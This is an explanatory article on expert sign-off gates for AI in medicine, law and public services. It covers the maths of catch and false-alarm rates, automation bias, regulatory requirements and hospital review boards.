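# Domain expert review as a gate for high-risk AI in medicine, law and public services

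## What an expert review gate is and when it reduces errors

An expert review gate is a point that an AI system, or a single output from one, may not pass until a qualified person in the field approves it. Hospitals, law firms and public agencies rely on these gates where a mistake could injure someone, lose them a case or cut off their income. The expert is meant to catch the software's errors before anyone acts on them. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors the expert catches, and how often the expert changes a right answer to a wrong one.

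Answering patients' messages is an everyday example of expert review. A patient writes through the hospital's online portal, a language model (software that generates text) drafts a reply inside the health record, and the draft waits until the doctor sends, edits or discards it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* includes a 103-word draft to a patient whose knee has stopped hurting but whose elbow is still painful. The draft mentions a possible x-ray or physical therapy referral, leaves that choice to a coming appointment, and says that no test results are available yet. The physician sent a 59-word reply instead. The word counts don't show whether the physician removed a mistake or simply preferred a shorter letter.

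AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls the clinician who reviews AI output the "final filter", but warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that organisations often adopt such software because experts make mistakes, then appoint the same experts to catch the software's mistakes. The paper finds the research on human oversight mixed, with some clear cases of people catching machine errors.

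### What reviewers can see, and when

Pre-release review is expert examination of a whole system before it is put into use. Reviewers run the system on many test cases and look for patterns. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) shows how large such an examination can be, though it tested systems already on the market. A panel of 29 board-certified physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 real requests from doctors for specialist advice, and the researchers scored AI recommendations against those ratings. A panel like this can establish how often a system leaves out an urgent test, but it cannot check the system's draft reply to a particular patient after release, or foresee that the doctor reading that draft will be at the end of a long shift.

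Case-by-case sign-off is expert approval of each AI output before it takes effect. The doctor with the elbow message can open the actual chart, may know the patient, and can keep the mistake from reaching them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this real-time oversight and give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. But the doctor doesn't see the full run of cases. If the software suggested x-rays slightly too often, each suggestion could still look reasonable on its own.

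Retrospective audit is expert examination of all outputs, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect. Auditors can look at many cases together and use later outcomes, such as a patient returning with a fracture. Gaube and colleagues describe a layer of oversight that works this way on data from days or weeks. They give the example of checking whether a system treats groups fairly, which nobody can judge from one decision. An audit comes too late for the people whose cases it examines. It can also easily miss rare errors. An auditor who reads 100 outputs has less than a one-in-ten chance of finding an error that occurs once in a thousand outputs. An audit is not strictly a gate, because outputs take effect before it happens. A deployer, meaning the hospital, firm or agency that puts the system into use, runs audits partly to find out whether its gates work.

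Policy documents often use different terms for the same ideas. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person "in the loop" who approves each decision, a person "on the loop" who watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Only the person in the loop signs off on each case, but a vendor's promise of "human oversight" can mean any of the three.

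### What can be wrong with an output

If the elbow patient's test results had arrived that morning, the draft's sentence about results would be false, and the doctor could catch the error by opening the record. Some false statements are even easier to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports on three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. Two of them recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. A doctor could catch this error just by remembering that the consultation took place by telephone.

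An omission gives the reviewer no wrong words to notice. If a patient mentions numb fingers and the draft leaves them out, every sentence in the draft can still be true. In three published audits of scribe notes that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. Wu and colleagues found that omissions, such as failing to suggest a necessary action, also accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in AI recommendations. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice-driven note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Since reading the draft closely is not enough, the reviewer needs to start from the consultation, or from an independent idea of what a good answer contains, and compare the draft with that.

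An AI output can also be wrong because facts are missing, even when its reasoning is sound. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* gives the example of a nurse who uses AI to draft wound-care instructions. The instructions are standard and correct, but the patient has an allergy recorded elsewhere in the chart. The AI has not misstated any fact it was given, so a reviewer who checks only whether the advice follows from those facts will approve it. The remedy is often to get the missing fact. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that a Dartmouth team used 146,000 portal conversations to compare AI-drafted replies with what physicians would write, and that the drafts frequently skipped follow-up questions. If a patient asking about an elbow had fallen on it the day before, advice to wait for the appointment could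 be wrong, and no one would know without asking.

### The basic calculation

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. Because the rates are calculated over different outputs, a suspicious reviewer can have a high catch rate and a high false-alarm rate at once. An override is any decision to reject or change an output, and it may be a catch or a false alarm.

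Call the AI's error rate e, the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate f. Assume that every caught error ends up fixed and that every false alarm turns a right answer into a wrong one. After review, two sorts of wrong answer remain. The AI's errors that the reviewer missed come to e(1 − c) of all outputs, and the right answers that the reviewer spoiled come to (1 − e)f. The final error rate is their sum:

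e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The table shows the results of a hypothetical reviewer checking 10,000 outputs from systems of differing quality. The reviewer catches half of all errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct outputs.

| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Errors missed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong after review | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 1,240 | 12.4% |
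| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 270 | 770 | 7.7% |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 285 | 535 | 5.35% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 297 | 347 | 3.47% |

The reviewer improves the system that is wrong 10% of the time and damages the one that is wrong 5% of the time. The reason is that a better system leaves fewer errors to find and more correct answers to spoil. Review helps only when the errors it removes, ec, outnumber those it adds, (1 − e)f. Rearranged, the condition is

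e > f/(c + f)

which for this reviewer is 3/53, or about 5.7%. Below that error rate the deployer would get fewer wrong answers by letting the output through unread.

The break-even point depends only on the ratio between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who overrides at random, with c equal to f, helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. Even a very high catch rate is not enough if the false-alarm rate is also high. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, illustrates its measures with a 99% hit rate (its name for the catch rate) and a 58% false-alarm rate. On the assumptions above, an overseer with these rates would improve only a system that was wrong more than 37% of the time. The formula can also be rearranged to give the highest false-alarm rate a deployer can tolerate, which is ec/(1 − e). If a system is wrong in 1% of its outputs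 and the reviewer catches half the errors, the limit is about 0.5%, or one spoiled answer in every 200 correct ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. AHRQ links it to time pressure and heavy workload, and describes a related problem in which people pay less attention when a system is rarely wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* quotes the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers of high-risk systems stay aware of the danger of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". In the calculation, automation bias lowers the catch rate and tends to lower the false-alarm rate too, because a reviewer who accepts nearly everything seldom rejects a correct answer. If the reviewer accepts everything, both rates are zero and the final error rate is e. The gate then takes time without changing accuracy, and everyone downstream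 wrongly believes it offers protection.

Some results from practice fall on each side of the break-even point. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after humans reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. When drafts are that poor, a few false alarms matter little. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied much better drafts. Six emergency physicians in Seoul edited AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 past cases, and three other physicians, who did not know which version was which, rated the notes from 1 to 5. Editing made the notes more concise (from 3.98 to 4.23) but slightly less complete (from 4.34 to 4.23) and slightly less correct (from 4.45 to 4.38). These are ratings, not error counts, and the losses were no longer statistically significant when the researchers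 kept only each rater's first look at a case. Still, slight losses are to be expected when people rework drafts that were mostly right, and the edited notes scored higher than notes the same physicians had written by hand.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula's largest omission is severity, since it counts a wrong dose and a wrong appointment time as one error each. If the errors a reviewer catches do ten times as much harm as those the reviewer introduces, the reviewer's break-even point in the table drops from 5.7% to about 0.6%, and sign-off is worth having even for quite a good system. Weighting by severity can also weaken the case for review, if the reviewer fixes trivial errors and misses dangerous ones. Wu and colleagues accounted for severity by weighting severe errors more heavily than mild ones in their scores. The share of cases in which AI advice had the potential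 to cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, so a deployer cannot use another product's figure for e.

Reviewing also takes money and time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes both in its model, where review is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds the chance of an error remaining after review plus the ratio of the review's cost to the loss from an error. That ratio is close to zero when an error is catastrophic, but can be large enough to rule out review when an error is trivial. If a review costs one-hundredth of what an error costs, the break-even point in the formula above rises from 5.7% to 7.5%. Cost alone can produce a threshold even if the reviewer never raises a false alarm. In an experiment with an AI model checking financial statements, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) counted each lookup as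 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. With those values, a full check was worthwhile only when more than 4.5% of the drafts were likely to be wrong. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing a drafted reply to a patient than they would have spent writing it.

An error is removed only if it is both detected and corrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of food-benefit payments in the United States, models these steps separately. Software flags 80% of detectable errors, and human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among those flags, so together they remove 64% of detectable errors. A failed correction still uses the reviewer's time, as when a doctor spots a wrong drug name and replaces it with another wrong one. Assuming that every false alarm makes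 a right answer wrong overstates the harm for free text, because a physician who rewrites a correct reply usually produces another correct reply and loses only a few minutes. The assumption is close to exact for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit.

A reviewer's catch rate also varies with the kind of error and with how common errors are. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial of AI-drafted discharge papers in a children's emergency department, where clinicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. The pooled rate of 55% describes neither kind of error. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that as targets became rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When a deployer installs a better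 model, therefore, both c and f may fall along with e, and figures from the old model will not give the new break-even point.

Reviewers and software may also fail on the same cases. In the Seoul study, the researchers found six AI drafts that left something out. Of the 36 versions physicians had written by hand for the same patients, 21 left out the same item. Song and colleagues took this as a sign that the missing details were minor. They may be right, but a physician who would not have thought to include an item is also unlikely to notice when a draft omits it.

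### Why agreement is not a catch rate

Deployers often haven't measured the catch rate and report a concordance rate instead, which is the share of cases in which the reviewer agrees with the AI, whether or not they are right. This rate is easy to collect because the software already logs every approval. But it is a very weak measure of safety, since a reviewer who approves everything unread would have a concordance rate of 100% while catching no errors.

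Less extreme concordance rates are no easier to interpret. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong and the reviewer agrees with the AI on 923 of the 1,000, a concordance rate of 92.3%. The 77 overrides could be 50 catches and 27 false alarms, as with the reviewer in the table, which would leave 77 wrong answers. If all 77 were catches, 23 wrong answers would remain, but if all were false alarms, the review would have raised the number of wrong answers from 100 to 177. A hospital that knows only the concordance rate cannot tell which of these happened.

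Records of editing have the same weakness, and some of their own. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its words, which may reflect good drafts or quick approval. Frequent editing is not reliable evidence that errors were corrected, either. In the children's emergency department, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but left in most of the bad abbreviations. Many edits have nothing to do with safety. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, reports that changes about scheduling took the most physician time in total, although changes to clinical interpretation took longer per message. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* reports that the researchers could not separate edits needed for patient safety from edits for style.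 They also set aside 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, because they could not reliably tell which ones clinicians had used as written and which they had abandoned or changed later in another program.

To calculate a catch rate from agreement data, someone has to know, independently of the reviewer, which outputs were wrong. The evidence can come from a second expert who judges the case without seeing the first verdict, a later outcome that settles the question, or mistakes that the deployer plants among the real outputs.

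## Deciding which uses need sign-off and who can refuse release

A hospital may use AI to schedule appointments, draft letters, suggest drugs and flag possible strokes. If experts had to approve every output from every tool, they would have little time left for patients. The break-even calculation also shows that their approval could add errors when a tool is very accurate. A deployer therefore has to sort its uses, mainly by how far the software goes before a person decides and how much harm a wrong output can do.

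### How far the software acts by itself

Decision support is software that gives a professional a recommendation, prediction or draft for a decision about a person. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for clinical decision support, from A0, where the software only supplies information, to A4, where it manages care by itself. The table places four tools on the scale.

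| Tool | Level | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the current guideline for a patient's high blood pressure | A0, informational support | Reads it and works out what to do |
| Ranks treatments for a patient's irregular heartbeat | A1, advisory decision support | Chooses one and writes the order |
| Drafts a reply to a patient's message, ready to send | A2, human-confirmed execution | Approves that reply before it goes |
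| Renews a stable patient's prescription under a written protocol | A3, bounded delegated action | Sets the limits, but doesn't approve each renewal |

The top level, A4 (adaptive autonomous management), would fit a system that managed a patient's treatment over months and adapted its own tasks.

Case-by-case sign-off belongs at A2. At A1 the software's advice has no effect until the doctor turns it into an order. At A2 the software prepares the action and the doctor releases it with a click. Liu and Liu want that authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so clicking to release an unread draft does not qualify. From A3 upwards the software acts without case-by-case authorisation. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

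The level applies to a task and its action within a workflow, so one product can have several levels. Software that suggests an antibiotic is at A1. If it also fills in the order for a doctor to sign, that function is at A2, and if it sends the order to the pharmacy without waiting for a signature, it is at A3. The model and its error rate could be the same in all three cases. A deployer that classified the product only at purchase would miss the change if a vendor's update or a local setting later switched on automatic sending.

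### How much harm a wrong output can do

A tool low on the autonomy scale can be more dangerous than one high on it. Bad advice from a tool that only advises can lead a doctor to give a fatal dose, while a tool that books appointments unsupervised may do little worse than waste a few hours. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper that scores autonomy and the severity of consequences separately. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a regulatory consultancy, one axis runs from general information to fully autonomous action, and the other from limited to severe consequences if someone relies on a wrong output.

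The examples show why a deployer needs both axes. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash scores low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain scores high, although both are only information. Among tools that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its score. Tools for patients may score higher than tools for doctors because patients usually can't check the answer. The FDA says its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither guidance nor a change of policy, but a hospital can use the grid today.

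Some hospitals already sort AI tools along one axis or the other. Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* quotes Mark Mabus, chief medical information officer of Parkview Health in Indiana, who classes tools as high, medium or low risk. Tools that influence diagnosis or treatment go through rigorous rounds of validation, while scheduling assistants get a lighter review. WakeMed, in North Carolina, has instead always kept a person between the AI and the patient, which is A2 or below in Liu and Liu's terms. This practice is easy to explain and enforce, but if applied without exceptions, it requires a person to be involved in giving directions to the car park as well as in setting an insulin dose.

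Sign-off also has to be feasible. A reviewer who has only 30 seconds, or who lacks the facts behind the output, can do little to protect the patient, however severe the risk. It is therefore reasonable to reserve case-by-case sign-off for outputs that could do serious harm and that an expert can check in the time available. Examples include a letter stopping someone's disability benefit and a court filing, which lawyers already have a professional duty to verify. Auditing a sample may be enough where harm would be slight and easy to reverse. The hardest uses are those where harm could be severe and there is no time to check, such as an alert during a cardiac arrest. The deployer then has to rely on evidence gathered before release or decide not to use the tool.

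A tool may also need sign-off for only some of its outputs. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, note that human review may not be necessary for every output if risk thresholds trigger it when it matters. A hospital could let the message software confirm appointment times without review but hold anything that mentions a medicine. The hospital would then depend on the software to recognise every message about a medicine, so it would have to test that step as well.

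### What the law requires now

A law can require a competent person to review AI output, or require only that such a review be possible. The table compares four sets of rules on this point: the FDA's guidance on decision support, the EU AI Act, the clinical safety standards of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), and a draft bill in Utah.

| Rules | Must a competent person review? | Must someone approve each output? |
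|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | No, but the software must make review possible | No |
| EU AI Act | Article 14 requires that oversight be possible; Article 26 requires competent overseers | No, except in some biometric identification |
| NHS clinical safety standards | Yes, a named clinician oversees the safety assessment of the system | No |
| Utah's draft bill | Yes, a licensed provider, for tools classed as assistive | Yes, before an assistive tool's output leads to clinical action |

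**United States.** Since 2016, US law has excluded clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's oversight of devices, if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the final guidance the FDA issued in January, explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as the patient's chart and published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also enable that professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

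FDA recommends several ways to meet this last criterion. For software that lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure, one of the agency's examples, the developer should state who the software is for, which patients it covers and what data it needs. The developer should also explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data the developer relied on and how the software did in clinical studies. The output should show the relevant facts about the individual patient and point out anything missing or unexpected, such as an absent lab result. FDA also warns against information overload and suggests putting the facts that matter most to the decision first.

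The criterion concerns what the software enables a doctor to do, so a doctor who accepts every kidney recommendation unread does not turn the software into a medical device. A developer can therefore satisfy the criterion completely even if reviewers at a particular hospital catch no errors. FDA discusses automation bias and says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it does not ask hospitals to measure a catch rate. The guidance is not binding, although the four criteria it interprets are law.

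The FDA is firm that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its output. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history and blood tests can escape enforcement. The same software predicting an event within 24 hours is not banned, but it remains a device under the agency's oversight. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical, so developers have to judge for themselves any case between the agency's examples, such as a prediction for the coming week.

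Software that advises patients or carers directly is outside this exemption and meets the definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that over the coming year the agency aims to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices and to draft guidance on generative AI.

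**European Union.** Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Like the FDA's criterion, this makes review possible but doesn't ensure that it happens. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires those people to approve every output, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watch list, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions.

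These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI within products that EU safety law already covers, which National Law Review says include medical devices. A welfare agency therefore has to prepare sooner than a hospital whose scanners contain AI. The Act also classifies AI that helps judges research and interpret the law as high-risk, but generally not the AI research tools that private law firms use.

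In the United Kingdom, two NHS standards require a named clinical safety officer: DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 for the organisations that put it into use. The officer must be a suitably experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could hurt patients and the safeguard against each, and a safety case report, which sets out the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

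A hospital cannot rely on the manufacturer's assessment alone, because some hazards depend on local use. A discharge-letter tool may be safe where a pharmacist reads every letter but unsafe on a ward where nobody does. The standards make the officer responsible for assessing these hazards, but not for reading the letters. A hospital needs the safety case before the system goes live, so an officer can in practice delay a release by withholding approval, but senior management is still responsible for the decision to deploy.

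Utah's draft bill comes closest to requiring real case-by-case sign-off. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, which a state office posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. An assistive system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". A directive system may act under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the case, and an integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A committee's approval of the whole system would not meet that definition. On a plain reading, neither would a provider's click to approve an unread output, although a regulator would still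 need a way to tell whether the provider had read it. The draft has no bill number yet and may change. Some US states already have laws requiring a clinician's decision when insurers refuse to pay for care.

### From request to decision in a hospital

If a hospital's own specialists build the kidney software and want to use it on their wards, no US law gives the hospital a standard procedure for deciding whether to allow it. Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, created a procedure for the tools its staff develop. *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions* (Loufek, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) describes Mayo's Software as a Medical Device Review Board, which began work in 2022.

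Most of the board's voting members are practising physicians in fields including cardiology, radiology, neurology and laboratory medicine. Lawyers, engineers, researchers and business staff also take part. Loufek and colleagues acknowledge gaps, including the lack of nurses. They also say the board has no direct link to patient review because the products are proprietary and the discussions cover business risks.

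A request first goes through triage. Most tools built at Mayo are not legally medical devices and take a fast track. The team spends a few hours describing the tool's exact scope and gathering evidence of quality controls, then regulatory experts review it for 30 minutes. A tool that might fall under the FDA's quality rules gets a full review, which takes about two weeks and includes at least one board meeting. The kidney software would probably need this full review, since decision support typically requires extra analysis.

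The board compares such a tool with the four legal criteria, products already on the market and its own earlier decisions. Where the FDA's position is unclear, it also asks, for example, whether the intended users have the training to judge the output themselves. The kidney software might do better on that point if only kidney specialists could open it. Documentation can also determine whether a tool counts as a device. Loufek and colleagues describe a ranked list of cancer drugs that is not a device because it comes with the information a doctor needs to review its basis, whereas a ranked list of depression treatments without that information is a device.

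The board's earlier decisions can go out of date when the FDA changes its guidance. Loufek and colleagues class type 2 diabetes risk-scoring software as a device, based on the FDA's previous guidance. The 2026 guidance includes a long-term heart risk score among the tools for which the agency does not intend to enforce device rules. A board that followed its earlier decisions might therefore be stricter with a diabetes score than the FDA would now be.

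At the end of the review, the team receives a report with the board's view of the tool's legal status and the controls it recommends. Loufek and colleagues describe no power to block a release. The report also does not certify how often the kidney software would suggest a wrong treatment. The board advises teams to verify and validate their software, but its own review focuses on regulation and risk. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* reports that Mayo has another advisory board that considers whether a tool is suitable for clinical use, and one made up of patients and community members.

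Joyce and colleagues set out a fuller path to a decision, based on a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers and regulators. It begins with a deployment team, which includes someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the software. For the kidney tool these could be a ward consultant and one of the developers. They submit a file that covers:

- the tool's purpose and intended users
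- its known risks, rated by severity and likelihood, with a safeguard for each
- test results, ideally from the hospital's own patients and planned workflow
- a monitoring plan, with the results that would lead the hospital to pause the tool and what staff would do without it
- the names of the people responsible for each task and for final safety decisions

A separate governance team then examines the file. Joyce and colleagues advise against having the same people on both teams, so that the consultant who wants the software doesn't help judge it. The governance team decides which questions the evidence must answer, asks for more information if necessary, and accepts or modifies each part of the file. It might limit the kidney tool to specialists for the first three months, or add a pharmacist's check on doses. It then reports its findings and recommendations to the hospital's AI governance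 body.

The risk management plan contains these conditions. A central inventory records the tool's purpose, its intended users, the conditions of use and the person accountable for it. Joyce and colleagues say that many hospitals' inventories also include the model version and approval status. The version matters because approval of one version may not hold for the next. The white paper recommends that hospitals consider a fresh review when a tool changes.

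The white paper does not specify who gives final approval for the tool to go live. It calls for the governance body to assign decision-making authority clearly, but does not say that the governance team can refuse release. Other hospitals also describe their reviews as advisory. At Bryan Health in Nebraska, five groups covering clinical, technical, legal, quality and data questions each have a 12-question assessment. A central workgroup combines the answers into a risk profile that helps the implementation team reduce problems early. An official at Valley Health System in New Jersey told Becker's Hospital Review that its AI task force makes recommendations because this "respects the independent authority of clinicians" to choose their own products.

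By definition, an advisory board is an expert review gate only if a tool cannot go live without its approval. One argument for letting a board advise but not veto is that a board that has to approve everything can become a bottleneck, which Mayo tried to avoid by adding staff. Another is that the clinicians who will use a tool may understand it best. But clinicians who have spent a year building the kidney software are badly placed to refuse it. The simplest arrangement is for the IT department to withhold access until a named clinician outside the project signs a record of the version, permitted users and conditions. If a senior executive can overrule a refusal, the record should include the executive's name and reasons, so that anyone investigating a later injury can find them.

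There is little evidence that any of these boards prevents harm. Loufek and colleagues report that hundreds of product teams have benefited from Mayo's board, but don't say how many tools it advised against or how many errors it prevented. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* lists faster deployment of approved tools among the benefits of the radiology AI board at a large UK teaching hospital. Speed is useful, but it isn't evidence of careful review, because a board that approved everything would also be fast. Outsiders could better judge a board from the number of requests refused, withdrawn or changed, with the reasons.

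### Whether developers' expert panels can stop a release

A deployer that buys a health or legal assistant will often hear that experts helped to build it. The published details mostly cover how many experts took part and how much work they did. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 physicians who had, between them, practised in 60 countries. When the legal technology company Casetext launched its assistant CoCounsel in 2023, it said that lawyers and engineers had spent nearly 4,000 hours training and refining the assistant on more than 30,000 legal questions. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, had its own lawyers design the tasks and grading for its BigLaw Bench test.

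These descriptions cover testing and training, but they include no vote on release and no score below which the experts could hold a product back. OpenAI formed another panel, the council on well-being and AI, in October 2025 and said that the company would remain responsible for its own decisions, which makes the council advisory. A developer may have given its clinicians or lawyers a veto without publishing the fact, but a buyer cannot assume so.

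Expert reviewers can be independent without having the power to refuse release. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that the experts who grade a medical AI product should be independent of both the company selling it and the company that made the underlying model, Innolitics reports. Employees like those who designed Harvey's test would not meet that standard. Where an answer has no single correct form, the agency suggests comparing it with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with how a typical clinician performs. Independent experts would still only supply evidence, while the FDA can keep software that needs its authorisation off the market. AI legal assistants generally face no equivalent regulator, so the developer decides whether to release them and the firm decides whether to use them.

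A buyer can ask the developer who had the authority to refuse release, whether that person reported to sales, and which version the experts examined. The answers are worth putting in the contract, along with a requirement that the developer give notice of updates. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals require vendors to highlight any version change that may affect patient safety, so that each hospital can decide whether its own approval still holds.

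## Choosing reviewers and defining an error

A hospital that wants experts to check its kidney software before it goes live has to choose the experts and tell them what counts as an error. Both choices can change the result, because competent doctors often disagree about the same case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite research in which agreement among pathologists reading breast biopsies was 75.3% overall and only 48% for borderline abnormalities.

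### Who should review

**Specialty.** Kidney specialists are the obvious people to judge advice about kidney failure. Wu and colleagues included 23 specialists in their panel of 29 and obtained three ratings for every possible action. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when grading answers in their own field. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded and could easily have missed a real effect, so their result is a poor reason to choose reviewers from outside the field.

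**Seniority.** Junior doctors cost less and are easier to recruit. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese test of medical AI, compared 90 physicians, 80 of them still in specialist training, with 45 who were more senior. Both groups judged whether AI answers met written criteria, and they marked similar shares as met, 51.0% and 54.3%. Their average agreement was 0.772 on macro-F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to agreement on "met" and on "not met". Junior doctors may therefore be adequate for checking answers against a list, but writing the list, or noticing a danger that isn't on it, may take more experience.

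Two reviewers can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it by majority. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, 94.1% of the cases that physicians graded had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were ties. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. A hospital can save time by assigning two reviewers to every case and adding a third only when they disagree.

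**Independence.** *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a diagnostic chatbot called Doctorina with eight physicians on 150 invented consultations in Polish. Doctorina's first choice matched the reference diagnosis in 82.0% of cases, against 57.0% for the physicians. Doctorina's developer ran the study, and a company has a stake in which cases and reference answers a study uses, though outsiders might have found the same gap. For their own study, Fox and colleagues define an independent clinician strictly, as someone who is not an author and had no involvement in the study at any stage.

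Reviewers should write down their own answer before they see the AI's, which might sway them. It also helps to hide the source of the material they review. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan, and its reviewers did not know whether a scoring criterion came from a translation program, a language model or a specialist.

Hisada and colleagues had one specialist revise each case and two other physicians review it separately. A group led by physician co-authors then settled any disagreements. A hospital should decide how to settle disagreements before the review starts, so that nobody can pick a method because it gives a convenient result. It should also keep the original verdicts, because the settled answer doesn't show that anyone had doubts.

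### Agreement beyond chance

A high rate of agreement between two reviewers can mislead in the same way as a concordance rate, because two people who approve almost everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In the hypothetical table below, two physicians judge the same 100 AI answers.

| | Physician B accepts | Physician B rejects | Total |
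|---|---|---|---|
| **Physician A accepts** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Physician A rejects** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers. But each accepts 90% of the answers, so by chance alone they would both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), which makes 82% agreement. Kappa is the agreement they achieved above chance, divided by the most they could have achieved above chance:

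κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each physician had rejected half the answers and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. The low kappa in the table is a useful warning because both physicians rejected only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them rejected.

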